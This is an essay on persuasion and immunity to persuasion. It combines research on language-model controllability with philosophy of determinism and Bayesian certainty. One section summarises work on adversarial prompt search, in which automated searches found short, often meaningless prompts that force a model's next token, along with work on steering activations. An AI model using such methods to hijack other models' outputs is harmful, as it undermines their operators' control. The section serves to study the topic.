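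A listener with two memory cells shows how this can happen. Each cell holds either accept or reject. The first contains her belief, and the second is a spare that starts out holding accept. The only input swaps the contents of the two cells. If she started by rejecting the claim, she now accepts it and the spare cell holds reject. If she started by accepting it, both cells still hold accept. She ends up accepting the claim in both cases, although the swap permutes the four possible states of the pair. The spare cell now holds her original belief.

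A second swap would restore her old belief. For agreement to last, the record of the old belief has to go somewhere that will not affect the belief again. In a brain, much of that record soon spreads as heat among too many molecules for anyone to recover it.

### What prompts can reach in language models

Researchers have studied reachable sets directly in language models, programs that take in text and estimate the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A user can affect the model only through its prompt, the text it receives, but an engineer can also change the numbers inside it. Researchers can therefore compare the effects of input with those of direct alteration.

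Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely put a standard language model in different internal states. Two prompts could produce the same state only if the model's parameters had exceptional values. Random starting values have zero probability of being exceptional, and ordinary training does not make them so. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding can give two prompts the same state, but the researchers found no such case in billions of comparisons on six models. They also recovered the exact prompt from the internal states.

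Suppose two copies of such a model have had different conversations and then receive the same argument. Their internal states will still differ, because the earlier conversation is part of each prompt, but both copies may give the same answer. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) conjectures that a model's layers bring prompts on related subjects to nearby internal states. If so, the differences would remain but be small.

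An engineer can change a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal state while it runs. Building on the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that this physical change almost surely puts the model in a state that no prompt can produce. One can list all the possible prompts, and each produces a single internal state at each point in the text, so the prompts reach only isolated points in a continuous space.

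This does not show that any belief is beyond the reach of inputs, because many internal states can go with the same belief. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats both kinds of intervention as ways of changing credences, with examples in a prompt working through likelihoods and direct alteration changing the prior. Either could produce the same final odds. The juror whose odds of guilt rose from 1/4 to 3/4 after the fibre match would have ended with the same odds if a surgeon had instead set her prior odds to 3/4.

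Other researchers have asked which outputs a prompt can make a language model produce. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) claimed that a well-trained model is controllable within a space of meanings, so that an adversary could steer it towards any state in that space. Later that year, *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) objected that this analysis left out meaningless text, and proposed definitions that cover any string of tokens.

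In their setup, the model continues a fixed text, and the user can put a prompt before that text. The reachable output set contains every output that some prompt would make the model produce. The model is output controllable if, for every fixed text, that set contains every possible output. Since this is impractical to test, they also defined a limited version, k-ε controllability. Given a collection of fixed texts with a target output for each, a model is k-ε controllable if prompts of at most k tokens can reach all but a fraction ε of the targets.

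Bhargava and colleagues proved a limit for self-attention, the component that lets the internal representation of each token take in information from the others. It treats representations as vectors, which have a length and a direction. Suppose that the fixed text alone would give one of its tokens an output vector whose part at right angles to the target has length L. The prompt has to cancel that part, and the most it can do grows with the number of its tokens. No prompt of k tokens can reach the target if

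L > k × γ

where γ depends on the fixed text, the component's parameters and the maximum length of the vectors that represent prompt tokens. The limit rules out fewer targets as prompts get longer. It applies to a single self-attention layer and does not settle what a whole model can produce.

They also ran an automated search for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. On 5,000 Wikipedia passages, the search found a prompt for the token that actually came next more than 97% of the time for all three models tested (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b). For the 75 tokens a model ranked most likely without an added prompt, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. When the researchers drew targets evenly from the most to the least likely, it succeeded 46.43% of the time for Falcon-7b. Sometimes a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the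 least likely tokens the most likely.

These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that would work. They also concern only one token of output. A prompt that makes a model print "guilty" need not give it any reason to think someone is guilty, and the search could use meaningless strings. So the experiments are better evidence about total immunity than about whether good reasons could have the same effect.

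Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extended this approach to conversations. They call a system controllable on a set of results if it can reach every result in the set from every starting state. The user may choose different inputs for different starting states, whereas the same synchronizing word must work for all of them.

Nobody can try every input, so Cheng and colleagues estimate reachable sets by sampling. If a randomly chosen input produces some result with probability at least p, the chance of missing that result in m tries is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With ten possible results and p = 0.05, 104 tries are enough to be 95% confident of having seen every result with at least that probability.

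In one experiment, researchers asked three models for stories at various levels of formality, and after each wrong attempt told the model whether its story was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns, even when the researchers allowed a margin of error and ignored a tenth of the starting conversations. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the requested level despite the feedback. In a separate comparison of Qwen models, the larger ones were more controllable.

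Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile, while the earlier study by Bhargava and colleagues found high success rates, but the two studies allowed different inputs. Bhargava and colleagues searched over arbitrary strings to get a single token, whereas the user in the formality experiment could only fill in a fixed template. Cheng and colleagues had also checked that some input would produce the formality levels they requested. An output can be reachable by one kind of input and not by another, so a claim that a listener is immune has to specify which inputs the persuader may use.

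Wolf and others argued in 2023, on theoretical grounds, that for any behaviour a model has a non-zero probability of showing, some input can elicit it. But prompts of limited length cannot elicit every exact sequence of words from a model that always chooses the most likely next token, because it gives only one continuation for each prompt. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 one-token prompts but 2.5 billion possible two-token outputs, so one-token prompts can reach at most one in 50,000 of them.

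In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) proved that a transformer, the kind of network most language models use, can produce only a finite number of different outputs, however long the prompt. They assume that the model cannot distinguish internal representations that are too close together. Longer prompts reach more outputs, but for a given prompt length, the proportion of sequences the model can produce falls exponentially once the sequences exceed a certain length. Choosing tokens at random does not remove the limit, since the model would still produce an unreachable sequence at most half the time. This limit gives little protection against persuasion, because a prompt may still easily change a model's answer from "no" to "yes" even if no prompt can make it output a particular book.

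A long prompt can even make the rest of the input largely irrelevant. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that when a prompt is much longer than the task, the model will probably give the same answer to every question that has the same length and last token. Such a prompt resembles a synchronizing word, but it overrides differences between the questions that follow it rather than between starting states.

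Yu and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt of limited length would bring a model's error on a task below a given level, even when the task consists of one question and one answer. The limit is a fixed power of the length of the desired answers. A proposed prompt is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds a suitable one or shows that there is none, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. A persuader with complete knowledge of a listener might therefore be unable to work out whether any short message would succeed. However, the result concerns the hardest cases, and the searches by Bhargava and colleagues often succeeded with only a few tokens.

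## Determinism and being moved by reasons

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Several philosophers have argued that if determinism is true, nobody ever changes her mind because of a reason. Speeches could still alter a listener's beliefs, but only in the way that a drug does. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

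1. If determinism is true, earlier physical causes fully explain every belief.
2. If physical causes fully explain a belief, nobody holds it for reasons.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody holds any belief for reasons.

The conclusion applies to determinists too, so if they are right, no reason persuaded them of determinism. Some philosophers infer that determinism is false. As SophistiCat (2018) explains on a philosophy forum, Popper drew a more modest conclusion in *The Self and Its Brain*, that nobody can rationally believe in determinism, although it may be true. Similarly, someone who has taken a drug that destroys the ability to reason cannot rationally believe that she has taken it, even though she has.

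### From Epicurus to Lucas

The Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, thought that everything consists of atoms and empty space. EpicureanFriends' *Episode 258* (2024) traces the self-defeat argument to his Vatican Saying 40. There he says that a person who thinks everything happens by necessity cannot criticise someone who denies it, because on that view the denial also happens by necessity.

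The remark assumes that criticism makes sense only if the other person could have avoided the mistake. But a teacher who corrects a pupil's sum may think the pupil could not have done better. She corrects it because the correction may cause him to get the next one right. A determinist can criticise her opponents for the same reason.

Ancient writers also credit Epicurus with the idea that atoms occasionally swerve at random. Sedley points out in *Epicurus' Refutation of Determinism* that random movements among our atoms might make us eccentric but would hardly make us free. They would not help us respond to reasons either. If a random swerve in a juror's brain settled whether she believed the fibre evidence, the evidence would have less influence on her belief than it has in a deterministic brain.

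C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, revived the argument in *Miracles* (1947) and aimed it at naturalism, the view that nothing exists beyond nature. A person can be a naturalist without being a determinist. According to *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011), Lewis held that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. Naturalists explain all thought by natural causes, which Lewis called irrational. He concluded that naturalism, if true, would be a proof that there are no proofs.

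The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas recalls in *Restoration of Man* (1992) that he thought of the argument in 1945, while debating a materialist at Winchester. In his version, determinists must regard their own arguments as conditioned reflexes, meant to produce a response in the listener and not really put forward as true. In *The freedom of the will*, he compares determinists with Marxists who say that every ideology merely reflects the class interests of those who hold it. A critic can reply that Marxism then merely reflects the interests of Marxists.

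The comparison is poor because class interest is a particular cause that tends to make opinions unreliable. A factory owner who opposes a tax because it would cost him money would probably oppose it even if it were a good tax, so learning his motive gives people a reason to discount his opinion. Determinism implies only that his opinion has some cause, which could be his financial interest or a careful study of the tax.

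### Anscombe's reply to Lewis

Elizabeth Anscombe, then a young philosopher at Oxford, made a similar criticism of Lewis in a paper she read to the university's Socratic Club on 2 February 1948, with Lewis present. Smilde reports that she accused him of confusing irrational causes with non-rational ones. Prejudice is an irrational cause because it often produces unreasonable beliefs, and someone who discovers that a belief came from prejudice should doubt it. A neuron firing is a non-rational cause that happens in good reasoning as well as bad, so discovering it is no reason to doubt the belief.

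She also questioned what Lewis could mean by asking whether reasoning itself is valid. People learn to call reasoning invalid by comparing it with valid reasoning. For example, a logic teacher shows her class one argument whose conclusion follows from its premises and another whose conclusion doesn't. The two arguments still differ in this way if physical laws govern the brains of the people who make them.

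Anscombe's most important point was that "because" can answer two different questions. Someone may say that a juror believes the defendant is guilty because certain cells in her brain fired, or because the fibre matched his coat. The first answer explains how her belief came about, and the second gives the grounds for it. A complete answer to one question does not rule out an answer to the other.

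*Distinguishing two theses in Anscombe's reply to C. S. Lewis* (2021) notes that Anscombe denied only that Lewis had shown naturalism about human thought to be inconsistent, and that she saw no sufficiently good reason to accept it herself. Many people in Oxford thought she had beaten Lewis. Lucas suspected that this owed more to gamesmanship than to the merits of the case. He says she did not beat him when he took Lewis's side in a second debate 21 years later.

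Lewis accepted some of Anscombe's criticisms. For the 1960 edition of *Miracles* he rewrote most of the chapter, replaced "irrational" with "non-rational" and distinguished the two senses of "because". He also asked a better question: how are the grounds for a belief connected with the fact that somebody comes to hold it? Anscombe thought the new version was a real improvement, and wrote in 1981 that nobody had answered this question.

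A person can have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a different reason. A juror might know that the fibre matched but believe the defendant guilty only because she dislikes his face. The match supports her belief but did not persuade her. Saying that it did would mean that her awareness of the match helped to produce the belief. So being moved by a reason seems to require that considering it helps to cause the belief. A complete causal explanation of a belief may therefore include the listener's consideration of reasons, though Premise 2 treats such an explanation as an alternative to them.

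### Caused and correct

The key presses and the wiring completely explain why a pocket calculator shows 56 for 7 times 8. The answer is also correct, because engineers designed the wiring to give answers that agree with arithmetic. If the user had pressed 9 instead of 8, the display would have shown 63.

A working calculator shows 56 when someone enters 7 times 8, and so does a broken one that shows 56 whatever anyone presses. The broken calculator is useless because its display does not depend on the question. Both displays have complete physical explanations, so having such an explanation cannot be what makes the broken calculator useless.

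Jurors can differ in the same way. One juror believes the defendant is guilty because the fibre matched, and would have become more doubtful if it had not. Another would have believed him guilty whatever the laboratory found. They can differ like this even if both have deterministic brains and the fibre was bound to match. To find out whether the first juror's belief depends on the result, we ask what he would have believed under the same laws if the result had been different, just as we ask what the calculator would have shown if the user had pressed 9.

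Defenders of Lewis reply that the calculator gives correct answers only because people built it to, and that it neither understands multiplication nor has reasons for its answer. They are right that a reasoner needs more than reliability, but the example still refutes the claim that physical causes rule out reliably correct answers. Philosophers disagree about what else a reasoner needs, and determinism does not obviously prevent a system from having it.

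Patricia Churchland defended determinism along these lines in 1981, in reply to John Eccles, a Nobel prize-winning brain scientist who believed that the mind is separate from the brain and that determinism would make all discussion pointless. She argued that a belief can have a cause in the brain and still be rational, because the process that causes it may be the weighing of evidence. Smith, in *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments*, calls her argument unsound and accuses her of misstating the libertarian position, which is that people make free choices and determinism is therefore false. A libertarian can think that a person causes her own free decisions, so they need not be random or uncaused. But a critic of the self-defeat argument can show that premise 2 lacks support without refuting libertarianism.

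A harder worry is that the voltages cause everything the calculator does and the number 56 causes nothing. If brains are similar, perhaps people are affected only by sound waves and neurons, and never by the content of an argument. This worry doesn't depend on determinism, since it would be just as serious if the laws governing the neurons involved chance. One answer is that the pattern of voltages represents the number, so the number can't change unless the voltages do. Whether that gives the number any influence of its own is a question about how minds relate to matter.

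### MacKay's argument about descriptions of one's own brain

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, was willing to assume that brains are deterministic. *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960) discusses how scientists can study the brain as they study the heart or the kidneys. MacKay did not think that breaks in the physical chain of causes would make choices freer. If a person's brain reflects what she is thinking, a choice unconnected to the preceding state of her brain would also be unconnected to her thoughts.

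MacKay argued in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, also from 1960, that a person facing a decision still has no prediction of it that she is bound to accept. Suppose a woman is about to choose between tea and coffee, and that any change in what she believes involves some change in her brain. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A scientist examines her brain, writes a complete description of its present and future states, and seals it in an envelope. As long as she does not read it, the description is correct.
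2. If she reads the description and believes it, her brain changes, because it now contains a belief that it did not contain before.
3. The description did not include this change, so it is no longer correct. She would be mistaken to believe it.

Everyone else can correctly believe the sealed description, and after choosing, she can agree that it was correct. But she could not have been right to accept it beforehand, although it was true. In *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Fink asks whether the indeterminacy of a choice lies in the world, in people's knowledge or in logic. MacKay places it in logic, since he allows that the physical outcome is fixed and that an observer can know it.

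The argument applies to complete descriptions, but most predictions are much less detailed. Suppose someone offers to sell the woman a cup of tea for her life savings, and the scientist predicts that she will refuse. Reading the prediction alters her brain a little, but she still refuses, so she would be right to believe the prediction and wrong to disbelieve it. MacKay's argument therefore covers only facts about a person that would change if she believed them.

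In the case of those facts, a persuader can show the woman the description, and she may believe every word, so she is not immune to persuasion. But the description will no longer be true once she believes it.

### Forecasts that stay true when people believe them

Forecasters may be able to get around this obstacle by allowing for the effect of the forecast itself. Economists and pollsters had faced the same difficulty before MacKay wrote. Publishing a forecast can change what people do, and so make a correct forecast wrong or a wrong one correct. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon argued that accurate public forecasts are nevertheless possible.

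Suppose a man dislikes being predictable. If people announce that he will come to a party with probability p, and he believes them, he comes with probability

0.8 − p/2

A forecaster who announces 0.8 finds that the true probability is now 0.4. If she announces 0.4, it becomes 0.6, and if she announces 0.6, it becomes 0.5. She could go on correcting herself in this way, and the error would halve each time. But she can find the answer directly by looking for a forecast that equals its own result:

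p = 0.8 − p/2, so 1.5p = 0.8 and p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53

If she announces 0.53, he comes with probability 0.53. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

A fixed point always exists if the true probability varies continuously with the announced one. On a graph with the announced probability along the bottom and the true one up the side, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve showing the true probability for each announced one cannot be below the diagonal at an announced probability of 0, or above it at 1. Since the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used, extends this result to forecasts of many quantities.

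If the true probability doesn't vary continuously with the announced one, there may be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that is correct once announced. Suppose a contrarian comes to the party with probability 0.9 if the announced probability is below 0.5, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Only 0.1 and 0.9 could be correct forecasts, but announcing either one makes the other the true probability. Announced predictions also fail for a simpler contrarian who hears only "you will come" or "you won't come" and always does the opposite.

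Perhaps no real person switches so suddenly. Suppose instead that the contrarian's probability falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The curve is now unbroken, and a forecast of exactly 0.5 is correct. But a forecaster who announces 0.501 makes the true probability 0.46, because the curve magnifies small errors forty times. A correct forecast can therefore exist but be of little use to anyone who has to estimate it. For whole economies, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

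MacKay had an answer for cases where a fixed point does exist. Suppose the scientist rewrites her description so that it will be correct if the woman believes it. It will then be incorrect if the woman doesn't, because her brain will lack the belief it describes. She would be right to accept the description, but would also make no mistake by rejecting it. The party-goer is in the same position. The forecast of 0.53 is correct if he believes it. But if he ignores it and remains convinced that the probability is 0.2, he comes with probability 0.7, so the forecast is wrong.

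Some situations have more than one fixed point. A bank may survive if its customers expect it to survive, but fail if they expect it to fail, because they will rush to withdraw their money. A trusted speaker could convince them of either, and they would be right both times. Customers could avoid false beliefs about the bank by rejecting any forecast that would be false once they believed it, but they could still lose their savings if the speaker convinced them that the bank would fail.

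### Agents who defy predictions

The contrarians at the party can defy a prediction only after they hear it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a person can also defy a secret prediction if she can work out what it must be. He called people who want to do this contrapredictive. They care more about surprising the predictor than about getting their best option instead of their worst.

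Suppose a general can attack by three roads, worth 10, 8 and 5 to her if the enemy expects her there. Surprise adds 6 to the value of any road, so the worst road is worth 11 if the enemy doesn't expect her, more than the best road if he does. She will therefore avoid whichever road he predicts.

Scriven assumes that she knows all the information the enemy has and has time to work out what it implies about her choice. If it implied that she would take the northern road, she could make the same inference and take another road, which would make the implication false. So the information either contains an error or does not imply which road she will take.

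The enemy can't outwit her by reversing his prediction, because she can reproduce every reversal and defy his final prediction. This leaves him no chance of being right, whereas he would have a one-in-three chance if she chose a road at random. A third person watching them both could predict her choice, unless she also knows what that person knows and wants to defy that prediction too. With three roads she can defy two predictors at once, but if three predictors each name a different road, one of them will be right.

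Scriven thought determinism meant that people could explain her choice afterwards. He thought his proof refuted only those who take determinism to mean that somebody could always predict the choice beforehand, and he did not conclude that her choice has no cause.

The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson found that Scriven's proof rests on a hidden assumption that the predictor and the general can both finish their calculations. *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) grants that both may have perfect knowledge and make no mistakes. But each has to calculate what the other will calculate, so the more work one of them does, the more the other may need to do.

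A simple case shows how this can fail. Suppose the predictor needs at least one more step of calculation than the general uses, and the general needs at least one more than the predictor uses. Then they can't both finish, however many steps each has available. If the predictor has a thousand steps and the general has five hundred, he finishes and she doesn't, so he predicts her correctly. If she has two thousand, she finishes and he has to guess.

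For any given predictor, there may therefore be a general who can defy him, but it doesn't follow that a single general could defy every predictor. Likewise, even if every argument fails to convince some mind, it doesn't follow that some mind resists every argument. Scriven could reach the stronger conclusion about generals by supposing that the general can postpone her choice until she has finished calculating, however long that takes. But the predictor could then do the same. Lewis and Richardson show that unless Scriven's assumption is true, neither would ever stop calculating, and they deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

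More recent work avoids the race by having the predictor announce its prediction. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red if someone enters the prediction that it will flash green, and green if someone enters red. Any competent engineer could build one. Suppose a predictor inside a deterministic universe knows that universe's laws and complete past state. It seems the predictor should be able to work out what the box will do, but any prediction it enters will be wrong. A faster computer would not help, because the box always responds after the prediction arrives.

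Ismael's solution is that no predictor inside the universe could have the information it would need. However many particles it has located, there might be another whose pull will change what happens a moment later. The laws imply a definite future only given the further premise that nothing else exists, which no amount of observation can establish. Under relativity, for example, a flash of light 200,000 kilometres away can reach the box in less than a second, and nobody beside the box can see it before it arrives. In a 2024 talk, *Laplace Meets Gödel*, Ismael argued that no physical theory allows an all-knowing predictor to exist within the world.

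She is right that determinism does not guarantee that anyone inside the world can predict it. But as other philosophers have pointed out, the predictor fails with the box for a simpler reason, which is that no one can enter a correct prediction into a working machine that makes every prediction entered into it false. This would be true even if the predictor knew everything, and even in a universe that was not deterministic. If the predictor has decided to enter green, it can be sure that the box will flash red, but it can't enter that prediction without making it false.

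The box is also easy to control, because anyone who wants a red light can enter "green". A person who always defied the predictions she heard could be controlled the same way. She could also defy predictions about her actions more easily than predictions about her beliefs. A juror who resents the prosecutor's confidence can vote to acquit out of spite, but she can't make herself believe that the defendant is innocent just to prove the prosecutor wrong.

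### Deterministic listeners

People who fear determinism are often worried about being controlled rather than predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* compares the fear to that of being a marionette, whose strings would be just as alarming if nobody could foresee its movements. The belief that determinism makes listeners helpless may rest on a similar picture, in which the persuader holds the strings. But determinism doesn't settle who or what can change a particular belief. The entrenched juror, who rejects the defendant's guilt whatever she hears, and the juror who always accepts it after two arguments in a row are both deterministic. The laws that fix their responses make the first totally immune to persuasion and the second easy to persuade.

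Introducing chance would not settle whether someone can be persuaded either. If a juror tossed a coin to decide what to believe and then ignored the trial, her belief would be unpredictable, but nobody could persuade her to change it. Another juror might have a 90 per cent chance of becoming more confident each time she heard an argument, and a persuader who kept offering arguments would almost certainly win her over.

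What the lawyers say can matter even if the juror's final belief is already fixed. It may be settled in advance that she will come to believe the defendant innocent, but only because it is also settled that the defence will produce a good alibi and that she will understand it. Someone who concludes that the lawyers' words cannot matter makes the same mistake as the sick man in an example known to the Stoics, who reasons that he need not call a doctor because he will either recover or not. He overlooks the possibility that he will recover only because he calls one.

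Being predictable doesn't make her unreasonable either. A friend who has seen that a set of accounts doesn't add up can predict that a competent accountant will reject it. The accountant's reasons make the prediction possible. In a deterministic world, a persuader who knew enough about a listener and had enough time could perhaps work out how she would respond to every speech he might make. If she were like the entrenched juror, he would learn only that none of them would persuade her.

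## Certainty, convergence and the average effect of evidence

A juror can follow Bayes' rule at every step of a trial and still be completely immune to persuasion about the defendant's guilt if her initial credence that he is guilty is exactly 0 or 1.

### Credences of 0 and 1

Conditioning multiplies a juror's odds of guilt by the likelihood ratio. If her credence in guilt is 0, her odds are 0, and multiplying them by any number leaves them at 0. A fibre match that triples another juror's odds leaves hers unchanged, and so do a thousand matches. A credence of 1 is just as fixed, because a juror who is certain of guilt has a credence of 0 in innocence.

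She can still take the evidence into account. Suppose she is certain that the defendant is innocent, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the police planted fibres from his coat. If they did, every fibre will match, and if they didn't, each fibre matches with probability 0.3. Each match therefore multiplies her odds of a frame-up by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. After five matches, her credence in a frame-up has risen from 0.01 to about 0.81, but her credence in guilt is still 0.

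In Yudkowsky's example, a grey man has to keep interfering with a mind to preserve one of its beliefs. This juror's prior of 0 preserves her belief without interference, and her credences remain consistent. So a totally immune reasoner can follow Bayes' rule, and anyone who thinks she is irrational has to object to her prior.

On a logarithmic scale where each doubling of the odds adds 1, a credence of 0.5 is at 0, 0.9 is at about 3.2 and 0.999 is at about 10, but a credence of 1 is infinitely far up. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that a reasoner who starts at a finite point would need infinitely strong evidence to reach certainty. By the same reasoning, no finite amount of evidence can bring someone back from certainty.

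### Cromwell's rule and regularity

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people never to give a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical falsehoods and truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the synod of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". In *Cromwell's Rule*, Rasmusen (2009) repeats Lindley's example of a man who assigns a prior probability of 0 to the Moon being made of green cheese. No number of astronauts returning with green cheese would convince him.

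Even a tiny credence differs from 0, because evidence can raise it. In *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell*, Cook (2008) discusses a drunk who claims he can predict coin flips. Suppose a listener gives his claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and he then calls twenty flips correctly. He was certain to do so if his claim is true, and had about a one-in-a-million chance if he was guessing. Her credence therefore rises to about 0.51, whereas a credence of 0 would have stayed at 0.

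Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires people to follow advice like Lindley's. They call this supposed requirement regularity. Hájek expresses it as a schema in *Staying Regular?*: if X is possible, then the probability of X is positive. Pruss (2021) supports regularity by pointing out that evidence should be able to confirm theories such as relativity, which it cannot do if they have a credence of 0.

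Another argument for regularity uses bets. A juror who gives guilt a credence of 0 should see no cost in promising to pay someone $100 if the defendant is guilty, even for nothing in return. But she might lose $100 and cannot gain anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, John Kemeny and Abner Shimony showed in 1955 that anyone who violates regularity is open to bets of this kind.

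This is a milder fault than inconsistency. Someone whose credences in a claim and its negation add up to more than 1 will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose her money whatever happens. The juror loses only if the defendant is guilty, and she is certain that he isn't, so the argument is unlikely to worry her.

The main objection to regularity is that it seems right to give some possibilities a credence of 0. Suppose a woman knows nothing about a coin's chance of landing heads and spreads her credence evenly over every value from 0 to 1. Her credence that the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.2, the length of that interval. Her credence that it is exactly 0.5 is 0, although the coin may well be fair. If she gave every exact value a credence of even one in a million, her credences in any million and one values would add up to more than 1.

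David Lewis and others suggested giving such possibilities infinitesimal credences, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. Easwaran, in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, argues that this popular proposal rests on two mistakes. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* adds that regular probabilities can change when someone moves a set of possible outcomes without altering its shape. Another response is to leave the credence at 0 but hold that the agent should still consider the hypothesis of a fair coin more probable than a contradiction.

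The woman's credence of 0 does not make her hard to persuade about anything practical. After enough tosses of a fair coin, she would be almost certain that its chance of landing heads was within 0.01 of a half. Her example is a good reason to doubt that every credence of 0 is irrational, but it doesn't justify a juror's credence of 0 in guilt, since the juror has only two possibilities to consider and can give both a credence above 0.

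A juror could also satisfy regularity and be almost immune to persuasion. If her prior for guilt were 1 divided by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, she would need to see about 2,100 matching fibres, each tripling her odds, before she thought the defendant as likely to be guilty as innocent.

### How a reasoner could lose a certainty

Conditioning can itself create certainties. When a juror conditions on the proposition that a fibre matched, her credence in the match becomes 1. If the laboratory later admits that it mixed up the samples, she cannot lower that credence by conditioning on the admission. It is still possible that the fibre didn't match, so conditioning conflicts with regularity.

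The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for learning without certainty. Suppose the juror examines the fibre in poor light and becomes 80 per cent confident that it matches the coat. Her credence in guilt would be 3/7 if she were sure of a match and 1/29 if she were sure there was none. Jeffrey's rule weights these two numbers by her new credences:

new credence in guilt = 0.8 × 3/7 + 0.2 × 1/29 ≈ 0.35

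If she later learns about the mix-up, she can reduce the 0.8 and recalculate. But Jeffrey's rule only prevents new certainties and does not remove existing ones. If she started with a credence of 0 in guilt, both 3/7 and 1/29 would become 0 in the calculation, and her updated credence would be 0 however well she saw the fibre.

She might lose a certainty by learning something to which she had given a credence of 0. The usual formula for a credence given some evidence divides by the credence in that evidence, so it is undefined when that credence is 0. But the woman with the coin still thinks that if it is exactly fair, it will land heads with probability 1/2. Some philosophers therefore follow Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi in treating conditional credences as basic. On their view, she could learn that the coin is exactly fair, and her credence that it is would go from 0 to 1.

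So a credence of 0 is guaranteed to stay at 0 only if the listener had given the new evidence some chance of turning up. The juror who suspected a frame-up had given some chance to every possible result of the fibre tests, so no result could end her certainty.

A reasoner could also replace her whole prior. Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes an agent who follows Bayes' rule if she had given her new information a probability above some threshold. Otherwise, she uses Bayes' rule to update a "prior over priors", her credences about which prior to use, and adopts the prior that is now most probable.

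For example, suppose a juror's threshold is 0.01. Her prior assigns guilt a probability of 0, but she has a credence of 0.05 that she should use a prior that assigns it 0.5. The prosecutor shows her that seven fibres out of seven match. Her current prior gave this a probability of 0.3⁷, or about 0.0002, which is below the threshold, while the other prior gave it about 0.24. Because 0.05 × 0.24 is greater than 0.95 × 0.0002, she switches to the other prior. When she conditions that prior on the matches, her credence in guilt becomes 0.9995.

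If she had instead applied the threshold to each match as it arrived, she would never have switched, because her current prior gives each match a probability of 0.3. So a prosecutor who wanted to persuade her would do better to present all seven matches at once.

Switching priors violates Bayes' rule, so someone who knew her habits might be able to make a Dutch book against her by offering some bets before the switch and others after it. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that a decision-maker who rarely switches is vulnerable only to small Dutch books. It seems reasonable to accept this small risk in order to escape a badly mistaken prior.

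### Hinge commitments

Ludwig Wittgenstein described a kind of certainty that does not seem to be a credence. In notes published after his death as *On Certainty* (1969), he compared some convictions to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. One of his examples is the conviction that the earth existed long before he was born. Philosophers now call such convictions hinge commitments.

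Suppose a lawyer offers a juror documents to prove that the world began five minutes ago, with false memories and old-looking records already in place. If the lawyer is right, nobody did the research the documents describe, so the juror has no reason to trust them. On Wittgenstein's view, her belief in the past is exempt from argument because she relies on it whenever she assesses evidence, not because she has collected a lot of evidence for it.

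A Bayesian could instead give the belief a credence of 1, and the juror would respond to the lawyer in the same way, but the explanation would be different. A credence of 1 is the top of a scale that measures support, while a hinge commitment is something she needs before she can measure support. The two accounts also differ about change. Wittgenstein compared a community's certainties to a riverbed, which guides the water but can slowly shift.

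One of Wittgenstein's own examples of a certainty was that nobody had ever been to the Moon, because everything people knew about physics seemed to rule it out. Astronauts landed there in 1969, 18 years after he died, and people accepted the news without much difficulty. Either the belief had never been a hinge commitment, or hinge commitments can give way to evidence.

The juror cannot protect her verdict by calling the defendant's innocence a hinge commitment, because she can assess fibres, alibis and witnesses without assuming that he is innocent.

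### How shared evidence produces agreement

Reasoners who avoid extreme priors can come to agree even if they start far apart. Suppose a doubter gives a new medicine a 0.1 chance of working, an enthusiast gives it 0.9 and a dogmatist gives it 0. They watch the same patients recover, and they agree that each recovery is twice as probable if the medicine works as it is if the medicine doesn't. Each recovery therefore doubles their odds that the medicine works.

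| Recoveries | Doubter | Enthusiast | Dogmatist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.947 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.986 | 0 |
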